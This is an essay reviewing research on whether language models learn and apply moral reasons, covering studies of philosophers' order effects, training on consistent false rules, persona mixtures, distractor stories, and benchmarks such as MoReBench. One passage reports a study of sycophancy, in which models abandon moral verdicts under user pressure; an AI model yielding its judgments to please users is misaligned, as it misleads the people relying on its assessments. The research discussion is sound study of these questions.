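*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) tested whether philosophers, who think about moral principles for a living, do better. The study varied the order of moral dilemmas, including ones like Denise's and Frank's, for 324 professional philosophers, as well as other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. It also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such as the one about means and side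 effects. For some of them, the principle seems to have followed from the verdicts they had just given. In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order still mattered after philosophers had been encouraged to reflect, and even among those who claimed expertise on the issue.

This is clear evidence that expertise doesn't protect people from arbitrary influences, but not that they don't reason. Someone who has just condemned Frank may judge Denise more harshly in order to treat similar cases alike. They would be reasoning from a verdict, even though they might have reached a different conclusion if they had read about Denise first.

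### Arguments that change what people do

There is also good evidence that arguments can affect verdicts and conduct. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the students who studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who studied charity.

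The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. The receipts are more convincing than a survey alone, because students could have changed their survey answers to please their teachers without changing what they ate. But they don't show which part of the teaching mattered.

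In a later study by the same researchers, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, but only half saw footage of factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between the two groups. So students didn't need the footage to change their opinions, although social pressure from the discussion could have contributed. Meat purchases fell again, possibly more among those who saw the footage.

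Haidt's model allows for this, since it gives reasoning a causal role mainly when people reason with each other. Mercier and Sperber (2011) go further in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, arguing that people evolved to reason in order to persuade others and to evaluate what others tell them. People are therefore biased when they look for arguments for their own side, but better at judging someone else's. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, only 9% of students who worked alone solved a logic puzzle, compared with 75% of small groups. The puzzle has a provably correct answer, which disputes about promises often lack, so groups may do less well on moral questions.

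This rewards a predictor more if people often change their minds in writing. Haidt thinks persuasion is notoriously rare in moral arguments. If people in the invented airport threads reversed their verdicts a tenth as often, tracking the complaint would save only about 0.03 bits per thread instead of 0.62. But a model also has to predict smaller concessions, such as Colin's about the short notice.

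### Two different lessons for a predictor

A model can learn which reasons produce people's verdicts from how those verdicts vary across cases, and it can learn how people usually justify verdicts from what they write in support of them. Learning one doesn't guarantee learning the other. A model might judge Evan more harshly than Dennis, as people do, but explain the difference with the kind of excuse the volunteers invented. Or it might learn from philosophy books to explain the difference between means and side effects perfectly, while its own verdicts depended on whether anyone was pushed.

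Learning operative reasons from ordinary text is probably the harder of the two. Psychologists can show the same person two stories that differ in a single detail, but forum posts differ in many details, and different people comment on each. A model that saw Gwen forgive other friends for cancelling at an hour's notice could infer that something else produced her verdict on Ruth, but it would rarely have that much information about one writer.

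But a reason that one person made up can still influence someone else. Gwen's points about Pete didn't lead her to condemn Ruth, yet they may be why Colin admitted that the short notice was shabby. If so, a model that learns to predict his concession learns something about a reason that changed a verdict.

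## What does a model learn from bad arguments and rival moral views?

Dale condemned Ruth because he wrongly believed she had never meant to come. But an unexpected word adds as much to a model's prediction loss in his post as in Gwen's. The loss doesn't distinguish sound arguments from sophistry, prejudice or honest mistakes, and online text has plenty of each. Lazar thinks models do pick up good moral reasoning from this text, but he asks why they would when so much of the reasoning in it is obviously bad.

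Perhaps bad arguments go wrong in many different ways while good ones recur, so the good ones stand out. Perhaps a model learns to tell speakers apart, and reasons well when it is predicting someone who reasons well. Or text prediction may teach a model to imitate every kind of speaker, good and bad, before later training selects one of the better ones. These explanations are compatible, but they differ greatly in how much of the model's good reasoning they attribute to text prediction.

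### Errors that cancel out

Suppose 100 people explain what was wrong with going to the concert. Thirty say that Pete was counting on Ruth, and the other 70 are split evenly among ten bad reasons. A model that learned these frequencies would give the good reason a probability of 30% and each bad one 7%. If it always wrote the most likely reason, it would write the good one, even though most of the people it learned from gave bad ones.

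*Transcendence* (2024) reports this effect in chess, where a model trained only on games by players below a certain skill level could outplay all of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the ratings as about 1500 for the model and 1000 for the players. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that the players don't share.

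Abreu and colleagues found the same with invented facts. They simulated 100 writers, each of whom got a random 20% of the facts right, and trained a small language model on the writers' text. The model's most likely answer was correct over 80% of the time. But when the researchers drew answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to 20%, about the same as the writers'. The improvement came from always taking the model's top answer.

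A majority vote can't remove an error that most people share. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still outdo its sources if those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. For two writers *a* and *b*, the model can beat both only if

average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0,

where *r* is the quality of a writer's answer to a question, *g* is the share of the text on that question that comes from that writer, and the average runs over all the questions. In other words, whoever answers a question better must tend to be the one who writes more about it. Lawyers probably do write more about law than other people. It is much less clear that those who write most about abortion or immigration reason best about them, and a grudge like Gwen's is a motive to keep posting.

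### Random errors and a consistent false rule

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text in which right and wrong answers were equally common. The text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring expressions and solving equations, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) into *ab* + *c* instead of *ab* + *ac*.

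To score a model, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced for a problem, and calculated

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(each wrong solution)].

A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in the text would score 50%. The results were:

| Connection strengths in the model | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one false rule |
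|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest model favoured correct solutions over random errors, and it scored almost the same, 59.4%, on a second set of problems. The smaller models' low scores don't mean they preferred errors. In a related test, a model of the smallest size assigned about a third of its probability to wrong answers even though its training text contained none.

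No model favoured the correct solutions over those that followed the consistent false rule. The scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov found a similar result with Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for example, "Japan" replaced every "France" and "Tokyo" replaced every "Paris".

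When the false rule was more common than the correct one in the training data, the smallest model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

Even the 59% preference for correct solutions doesn't help a model predict this text. A perfect predictor would split its probability evenly, and giving 59% to one side adds about 0.02 bits of prediction error per problem. So the preference comes from how limited models learn, and better prediction needn't strengthen it. In a similar test on new problems, models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors, with no upward trend as size increased.

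### Why Krestnikov withdrew the compression explanation

Krestnikov originally attributed the difference to compression. A single method produces all the correct solutions, but random errors follow no rule, so a model would have to store them one by one. A consistent false rule is as compact as the correct one, so compression favors neither. If this is right, the advantage of correct solutions should grow as the false system gets more complicated.

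Adding a second false rule didn't raise the correct solution's share of the probability in Krestnikov's experiment, where one of the two rules was picked at random for each problem. When Krestnikov added up all the wrong solutions, the correct one's share was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two. The model did prefer the correct solution to a single wrong one more often, in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%. But this can happen without the correct solution becoming more probable. If a model gives it half the probability and splits the other half evenly between two wrong solutions, the correct solution is more probable than either of them.

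Krestnikov then lengthened a single false rule. The rule added a number from a stored list to part of the answer, and the list held between 1 and 64 numbers. The 86-million-parameter model's share for the correct solution, measured against all the possible wrong ones, was 55.6% with one stored number and 51.3% with 64. Since neither test showed the predicted rise, Krestnikov withdrew the claim that these experiments show the effect of compression.

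The 55.6% figure is also an exception to the main finding. A rule with one stored number is consistent, yet models of every size favoured the correct solution over it. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

Whether the model could predict the error did seem to matter. In the larger models, the share for the correct solution fell to between 43% and 45% when one digit in the problem determined which false answer appeared. This may mean only that those models were less confident in their arithmetic. They still gave the correct answer a higher probability than that particular false one.

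The withdrawal doesn't refute the argument that training rewards learning rules, but a false rule can lower the loss as much as a true one if enough people write as though they believe it.

### From false algebra to rival moral views

Krestnikov makes no claims about released models and leaves open what happens with rival belief systems in the real world. If the result carries over to ethics, it is worrying, because prejudices tend to be consistent. People who discount the interests of a caste or a race usually do so consistently, and a model can learn the pattern from their verdicts. Choosing the most likely answer might filter out an odd excuse, such as the band not having played in the city for ten years, but keep an ideology that millions of people share.

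Moral text has an advantage over the false algebra because people object to each other's views. Krestnikov's main experiments include no objections to the false rule that *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false results against other kinds of problem, the 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 60.5% of comparisons, up from 51.4%. This is weak evidence because the same kind of comparison had misled Krestnikov before. Moral views are also rarely open to such a clear check, and their defenders usually have a reply.

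The result is also harder to apply to ethics because ethics has no agreed answer key, whereas a computer program can verify the algebra. One person may hold that a promise binds you until the other person releases you, and another that you should break it whenever that does more good. Both views can be consistent, and both have able defenders. To calculate the correct view's share, a researcher would first have to decide which view is correct. Even if one of them is, Krestnikov's results give little reason to expect that learning to predict text would lead a model to favor it, whether or not moral truths could shape text.

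### Predicting what this speaker would say

When consistent views conflict, a predictor does best by working out who is writing. Suppose half the posters on a forum hold the strict view of promises and half hold the view about doing more good. Someone describes breaking a promise in order to help a stranger whose need was greater. The strict posters condemn this 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. All these numbers are invented. The predictor's surprise depends on what it knows about the poster:

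| What the predictor knows | Probability of the likelier verdict | Average surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the poster | 50% | 1.00 |
| The poster's verdict on one similar case | 82% | 0.68 |
| Which view the poster holds | 90% | 0.47 |

Telling the two views apart lowers the predictor's loss by up to 0.53 bits per verdict, but working out which view is right doesn't lower it at all. If the predictor treated the strict view as correct and predicted more condemnation from everyone, its loss would rise.

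Models seem to learn something like this about factual claims. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small models on pairs of statements. Usually both statements were true, but occasionally the correct answers in both were replaced with random ones. A model could therefore use a false first statement as a sign that the second was less likely to be true. The models memorised the facts quickly. Much later, they began to distinguish true from false statements internally, and gave the true answer a lower probability after a false statement.

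Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta trained on ordinary text, behaved similarly. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This makes sense because a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the earth is flat. The model can encode the right answer and still predict the wrong one when the earlier text suggests that the writer will get it wrong.

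However, "true" in this work means the answer that appears most often in the training text. If a model learned to sort moral claims in the same way, it would separate common opinions from unusual ones, and it would put people who opposed slavery when nearly everyone accepted it in the same group as cranks.

Assistants can also answer as a different speaker on request. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged people who described their own moral dilemmas. It leaned towards blame in every role it played, but it was harshest as someone on the authoritarian right and more lenient as someone on the libertarian left.

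### One voice from many

A base model's prediction can be written as a mixture of speakers, as Abreu and colleagues do for their simulated writers:

*P*(next words | text so far) = sum over speakers of *P*(speaker | text so far) × *P*(next words | speaker, text so far).

If a thread reads like Gwen's forum, the model gives most of the weight to Gwen and Colin. Lazar similarly describes a base model as a superposition of billions of possible personas, and thinks that later training brings one of them forward. If so, an assistant's good moral reasoning is partly the developers' doing, because the model learned both the thoughtful voice and Dale's from text prediction.

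*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Its researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of two assistants that corresponds to the assistant character, then pushed the activity of the matching base models in that direction. When the base models then described themselves, they tended to sound like helpful kinds of people. This suggests that later training mostly built the assistant from human characters that the base model could already produce.

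Base models also make some moral distinctions without later training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven base models each had separable representations of five moral foundations, such as care and fairness. Later training rearranged these representations but didn't introduce them. This is good evidence that text prediction teaches a model to recognise different moral concerns, but a model can distinguish an appeal to loyalty from an appeal to fairness without having learned which should take priority.

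Later training can strongly affect which moral verdicts a model abandons under pressure, though. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared these patterns across models that shared a base but had different later training. An earlier version of the same model, saved partway through its later training, predicted most of its pattern. A sibling model predicted far less, and the base model predicted least. The base predicted more for some models that had skipped the usual training on example answers.

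*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 15 models from six families to try to separate the effects of text prediction and later training. The consistency of a model's moral answers within one role varied more than tenfold across models and depended on the family, not the model's size, which points to later training. The shift in answers between roles varied much less and didn't depend on the family, which points to text prediction. This evidence is indirect, because families can also differ in their training text.

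### A base model and assistants on the same test

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked a base model and a range of assistants which of two states of the world they would prefer. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, from worst to best, and had the models compare every version with the same 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should still prefer it when the outcome gets better.

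For each ladder and each alternative, the researchers recorded how often the model chose each of the seven versions. This gave 3,000 curves per model. A curve passed if it never fell from one version to the next better one. In an essay about the study, Lazar describes the score as the proportion of cases that broke the order, which would make a low score good. The paper defines it as the proportion of curves that passed, so a higher score means more coherent preferences:

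| Model | Curves that passed |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, answering immediately | 25.3% |
| GLM-4.5 assistant, reasoning first | 70.7% |
| GLM-4.5 assistant, answering immediately | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning first | 80.1% |

A statistical test found that the base model chose the better versions more often in 87.4% of its curves. An appendix reports the opposite trend for the base model, which is hard to reconcile with that test.

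A mixture of voices doesn't by itself explain the low score. If every speaker became more likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved, a mixture with fixed weights would too. For such speakers to produce the low score, the weight on each would have to change with the wording of the statement.

Some of the gap may also come from the scoring. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, but scored the assistants by counting the answers they gave. The assistants usually gave the same answer every time. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% passes even though no improvement changed the model's answers, while a curve of finely graded probabilities can fail because of a tiny dip. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's curves were notably flat.

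Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so GLM-4.5 Base may have learned more about what makes outcomes better than its choices show. Even so, a gap of at least 60 points between models from one family is a good reason not to treat an assistant's answers as a measure of what it learned from text prediction. The assistant's coherence might come from the text, from later training, or from the way later training draws on the text. To isolate the effect of text prediction, researchers would need to test base models on text they would naturally continue, such as a forum thread, and score the assistants in the same way.

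Models were less coherent about religion and personal freedom, where they passed 38% to 43% of the curves on average, than about life and species, where they passed 68% to 89%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. Lazar suggests instead that an assistant's preferences are coherent on topics close to its later training and revert to the base model's mixture elsewhere. There were too few ladders to tell which explanation is right, with just one about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

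### Knowing every side's reasons

Training text also contains judgments about arguments. People write that an objection misses the point, or that a concert is a worse reason than a hospital visit. A model that predicts these replies learns which arguments people accept, and this could help it recognise good ones. But the replies also depend on who is speaking. A defender of a caste system will call an appeal to equality naive, and training rewards the model for predicting that reply.

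A model that predicts moral discourse very well could give the best case for every moral view and each side's replies to the others. To tell which case is better, it would also have to give some speakers' judgments more weight than others', and lowering the prediction loss doesn't require that. Always choosing the most likely answer favours whatever most people write. Later training can make the model write like someone who reasons well, but then the developers, or the people whose feedback they use, have judged who reasons well.

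## Can language models pick out and apply moral reasons in unfamiliar cases?

Models have read a great many stories like Ruth's, in which someone lets a friend down for the sake of something more fun. A model that condemns Ruth may have picked up on Pete's reliance on her, or it may have recognised the kind of story that people usually call "wrong". Researchers can find out which by changing the story. Suppose one model tracks the reasons and another relies on the word "promised":

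| Change to the story | Model that tracks reasons | Model that relies on "promised" |
|---|---|---|
| The move is on Sunday | Same verdict | Same verdict |
| Ruth took her mother to hospital instead | Milder verdict | Same verdict |
| Ruth said "you can count on me" and never "I promise" | Same verdict | Milder verdict |

Changing the day doesn't distinguish the two models, because it affects neither one's output. Sending Ruth to the hospital changes only a reason, and the new wording removes only the word, so either change would distinguish them.

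Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities call for tests of this kind in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (2026). They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to testing for competence is what they call the facsimile problem, that a model may imitate reasoning without understanding it. This makes famous dilemmas poor tests, because models have been trained on them and on experts' commentary about them. Haas and colleagues want adversarial questions that are new to the models and designed so that models can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear.

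UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, illustrates the approach with the example of lying to your spouse. This is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week makes no difference. Researchers would vary many such details, both relevant and irrelevant, in each question. They would also vary the format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question in short-reply and multiple-choice form. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, but his main complaint is that people credit them with moral expertise before anyone has a test for it.

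Few existing tests come close to measuring whether models can pick out and apply moral reasons in unfamiliar cases. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, a third tested whether models weigh the relevant features of a case, and by their count only one required models to extract those features from a raw stream of information.

### Relevant details among irrelevant ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual test cases already identify most of the moral considerations for the model. In one published dilemma, a company sends a product reviewer called Emma a product she finds potentially harmful to users. She must choose between criticising it publicly and keeping quiet to protect her relationship with the company. Almost every detail in the story is morally relevant, and the final question states what is at stake.

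For comparison, the researchers prepared new cases with the loaded words removed and irrelevant details left in. In one, Ethan inspects a home for a cat rescue. It's a warm day, and a train goes by. Three thin children in clothes with holes try to hug him, and boxes and bags cover the floors. Ethan decides the home isn't suitable for a cat. The story never mentions neglect, so the reader has to notice that the children may need help.

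The researchers ran one experiment with 12 published dilemmas and another with 12 new cases. Six models and some online volunteers listed the relevant features of each case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, recommended an action and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them. The analysis gave each model a strength β, with the human answers set at 0, which implies that assessors would prefer the model's answer with probability 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵝ). For picking out the relevant features, this gives:

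| Model | Published dilemmas | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference from people |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference from people |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference from people | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference from people | No clear difference from people |

Four models did better than people on the published dilemmas, and three did worse than people on the new cases. The differences are modest, and the models were compared with the best of several human answers to each case. On the new cases, no model did clearly worse than people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

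Something other than the irrelevant details may have caused the drop. The published dilemmas may have been in the models' training text, while the new ones almost certainly weren't. The new ones also lacked words like "harmful" that signal what matters. Either explanation could still support the sceptic's view, since it would mean the models had been relying on memory or on cues. But different volunteers wrote the human answers the second time, and they may have written better ones.

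The assessors are another weak point. They rated professional philosophers' answers to the new cases no higher than other people's. Philosophers may have no advantage with everyday problems, or the assessors may not have recognised good analysis. Lazar, who worked on the study, has since written that such ratings often depend on an answer's length and style.

Kilov and colleagues also point out that readers expect whatever a story mentions to matter, another of Grice's rules of conversation. A model that predicts ordinary text would benefit from learning this rule, since writers seldom include irrelevant details. If a model listed the cold day among the relevant features, it might be applying the rule to a story designed to break it. But people follow the rule too, and the volunteers did at least as well as the models on these stories.

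### A bad smell before a hard choice

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the dilemmas the same and put an unrelated story in front of them. They chose 30 short stories, 10 of them pleasant, 10 neutral and 10 unpleasant, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The model then had to choose between two actions, one of which followed a common moral rule and one of which broke it. Many choices were easy, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run or ignore them. The score was

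*P*(follows the rule) / [*P*(follows the rule) + *P*(breaks the rule)].

Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, scored an average of more than 30 percentage points lower on easy choices when an unpleasant story came before the question. This is the study's most quoted result, but the presence of any story, rather than its emotional content, seems to have caused most of the drop. Every kind of story lowered this model's score, even the pleasant ones. Across the models tested, unpleasant stories lowered the score on easy choices by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral stories did.

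The answers of the largest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, changed much less. Unpleasant stories made it slightly less likely to follow the rule in easy choices. Compared with no story, they had no statistically clear effect on its harder choices or on its judgments of other people's behaviour in two further datasets. One of the small models, Qwen3-4B, however, became over 20 points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong.

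Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When a story about a messy roommate came before one dilemma, Qwen3-4B reasoned that "maybe the user is in a bad mood". It was working out what a person who had just had that experience would likely do.

This is a sensible way to predict a story. Someone who has had a horrible morning may well be less likely to stop for a stranger, so the foul smell helps predict what the person will do, although it has no bearing on what the person ought to do. Shaw and colleagues suggest that people in training text often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, and that training a model to give probable responses may therefore conflict with training it to give ethical ones. The model might have learned a great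 deal about how people respond to reasons and still answer badly, because it is predicting what someone will do.

### Why a larger study found little effect

Five months later, a team that overlapped with the one behind the cat-rescue case reported nearly the opposite result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases. They then showed the models each case again with an irrelevant chat history, with irrelevant details added, or after one of Shaw and colleagues' 30 stories.

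To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that represents each feature's meaning as a string of numbers. They matched every feature on one list with the most similar feature on the other, then averaged the similarities. A score near 1 means that the lists have nearly the same content. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, while lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what kinds.

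A model with only half a billion connection strengths did far worse, and several of its scores were about as low as those for unrelated cases. So the measure can detect a model whose answers have little to do with the case. It is much worse at detecting one serious mistake, because any average over a long list can hide a single bad item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lists eight sensible features of the hospital case, each with a best match of 0.85, and adds that the grandmother has blue hair, with a best match of 0.5. The average falls only to 0.81, well above the score for unrelated cases. If the model then based its recommendation on her hair, the test would not reveal it.

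The two studies also differ in ways that could explain their results:

| | Shaw and colleagues | The 1,000-case study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small ones and GPT-4.1 | Eight recent ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Reasoning before answering | None in the main test of choices | Set to high |
| Task | Choose an action or judge one | List the relevant features |
| What counts as a failure | A less probable right answer | A list with a different meaning |

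The stories were the same, so something else must explain the difference. Better models and more reasoning probably account for part of it, given how steady GPT-4.1 was and how much reasoning helped the small models. The change of task may account for more, since a model can list the injured stranger as relevant both before and after reading about a foul smell and still become less likely to stop and help.

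Another difference in design helps explain why models did worse in the 2025 experiment with new cases. The researchers removed morally loaded words from those cases, but they selected the 1,000 cases partly for such words. They scored each case with a dictionary of moral words, rejected those that scored too low, and favoured the clearest examples of each moral concern. Added details diluted these words without removing the moral content. The larger study shows that recent models can find clearly signalled moral features among irrelevant details, which is easier than noticing that the children in Ethan's story might be neglected.

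Neither study shows that models beat humans, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of written cases, although Lazar, a co-author of both, writes that models do. The larger study had no human participants for comparison, and in the only experiment with philosophers, no model clearly beat even the non-philosophers at this task. Lazar also acknowledges that the larger study's test may be too easy to show differences between good models.

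Kilov and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they call stability necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that answered every case with "consider the harm, the fairness and everyone's feelings" would be perfectly stable without being morally sensitive. Their test changes only irrelevant features, like moving Ruth's promise to Sunday, and never a relevant one, like sending her to the hospital.

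### Changes in wording

Rewording a question can test more directly whether a model relies on cues. Shaw and colleagues cite Oh and Demberg (2025), *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, among several audits in which models' results depended on small changes such as the order, wording or labels of the answers. Calling an option "A" instead of "B" gives a model no moral information, so a verdict that changes with the label doesn't rest entirely on reasons, though it may rest on them partly. The order of the dilemmas also affected the professional philosophers' verdicts, and few would conclude from this that philosophers ignore reasons.

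Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models show stronger cognitive biases than people do in moral decisions. This is a little surprising if models reproduce what people write, because a good predictor should give each answer about as often as people do. Always choosing the most likely answer could explain some of the difference, since an answer that most people give would become the one the model gives every time. Later training could also strengthen a bias, so the result doesn't show which biases the model learned from text.

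### Writing the marking criteria

Other researchers have tested whether models can say everything that matters about a case. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas, for which philosophers wrote marking criteria. The 500 public cases have between 10 and 30 criteria each, weighted by importance. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Another model marks the answers. Even strong models' answers met only about 60% to 75% of the weighted criteria.

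Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that this compares two different tasks. The philosophers had to think of everything that a good answer might include, while the models had to write one answer. A sensible adviser leaves out minor points, and so loses marks. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked seven models to write marking criteria for 100 of the cases, and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them:

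| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's criteria | Score for the model's open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The result is good evidence that the strong models can say more about a dilemma than they do in their open answers. The models are also unlikely to have copied the philosophers' criteria, since several small models that predate *MoReBench* did almost as well.

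But the results from those small models, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters, are also the best reason to doubt that the task is demanding. The three large models beat the four small ones by about 15 points on average in the open answers, but by only about 3 points in the criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, a long checklist might cover most of the philosophers' points whatever the dilemma. For example, one criterion in the data asks whether the answer lists the people affected, which would be fair to ask about almost any moral problem.

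To help decide between these explanations, researchers could test whether the criteria a model wrote for one dilemma also cover the philosophers' points about another. If criteria about a dying grandmother covered 70% of the points about a product reviewer, a score of 81% on the right case would be unimpressive. If they covered 20%, even the smallest model would have picked out much that was specific to the case.

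Zhu and Lazar's comparison gives some reason to suspect that the models make generic points. Across 11 models and 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, they counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' criteria and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. But about 59% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom, framing or humility about what one knows, such as separating facts from assumptions. Only 15% concerned consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 36% of the philosophers'. The models did raise some substantive considerations that the philosophers often missed, including deception, dignity and shame.

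Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations, but in the study of distracting stories, its easy choices shifted by more than 30 points after an unpleasant story. A model can therefore list what matters without basing its choices on it. The same is true of people, but we wouldn't consider someone morally competent if they could recite the considerations and then left the injured stranger on the road because of a bad smell.

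### How general a criterion should be

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too strict by *MoReBench*'s own standard, under which a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some criteria combined several demands, or required an answer to make a point in a particular way. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 44% of the 11,450 criteria to make them more general. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

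The rewriting shows that the original scores depended heavily on the criteria's wording, so a score of 70% wasn't good evidence that models reason badly. The new score of 89% may not show that they reason well, because a general remark can more easily satisfy a more general criterion. After the rewrite, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0%, almost five points above the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps small models are that good at analysing dilemmas, but the new criteria may no longer distinguish a thorough analysis from a bland one.

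Nobody has measured how well philosophers' open answers would score against either version. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without this comparison, a score of 60% could be better than, worse than or the same as people's. They also leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Reconstructing an argument

A list of considerations doesn't show how they support a conclusion. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested models on this connection, using arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave models either the premises or the conclusion of an argument and asked for the other.

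One argument against the view that only pleasure has intrinsic value concerns a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure and no pain but cuts its user off from reality. If only pleasure and pain mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But refusing it isn't irrational, because friendship, knowledge and achievement have value of their own.

The score combined precision, the share of a model's claims that matched the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer that the model found:

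F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect, but Kierans and colleagues found that much of the shortfall came from the format. Models often gave several possible conclusions when the reference answer had one. In one condition, Claude Opus 4.5 usually found the right conclusion, with a recall of 0.80, but its precision was only 0.34, so its F1 was about 0.48. Models also lost points for splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves.

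The researchers then tested five models with clearer instructions. Telling the models how many premises to find raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66, and the other models with reported figures improved by similar amounts. A short explanation of what counts as a conclusion also helped most models. All five scored between 0.65 and 0.68 when the researchers picked the best conditions for each model after seeing the results, but this overstates the models' ability because it favors lucky runs. Using the same improved instructions for every model raised the average from 0.51 to 0.58.

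Another check removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises. Scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by between 0.13 and 0.27. Kierans and colleagues take this to mean that the models had already learned these well-known arguments. But a model that had not been trained on the argument might not need the passage either, because the premises about the pleasure machine are enough to work out the conclusion. The check therefore doesn't show whether the models recalled the conclusions or inferred them. Unpublished arguments would be a better test, particularly if some had premises that didn't support the expected conclusion.

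Both the low and the higher scores are therefore weak evidence about what models can do. The marking model agreed only moderately with a human marker, a single person checked the reference arguments, and no philosophers took the test for comparison. Kierans and colleagues also note that reconstructing an argument doesn't show that a model could apply a moral theory to a new case.

### Rules that deserve an exception

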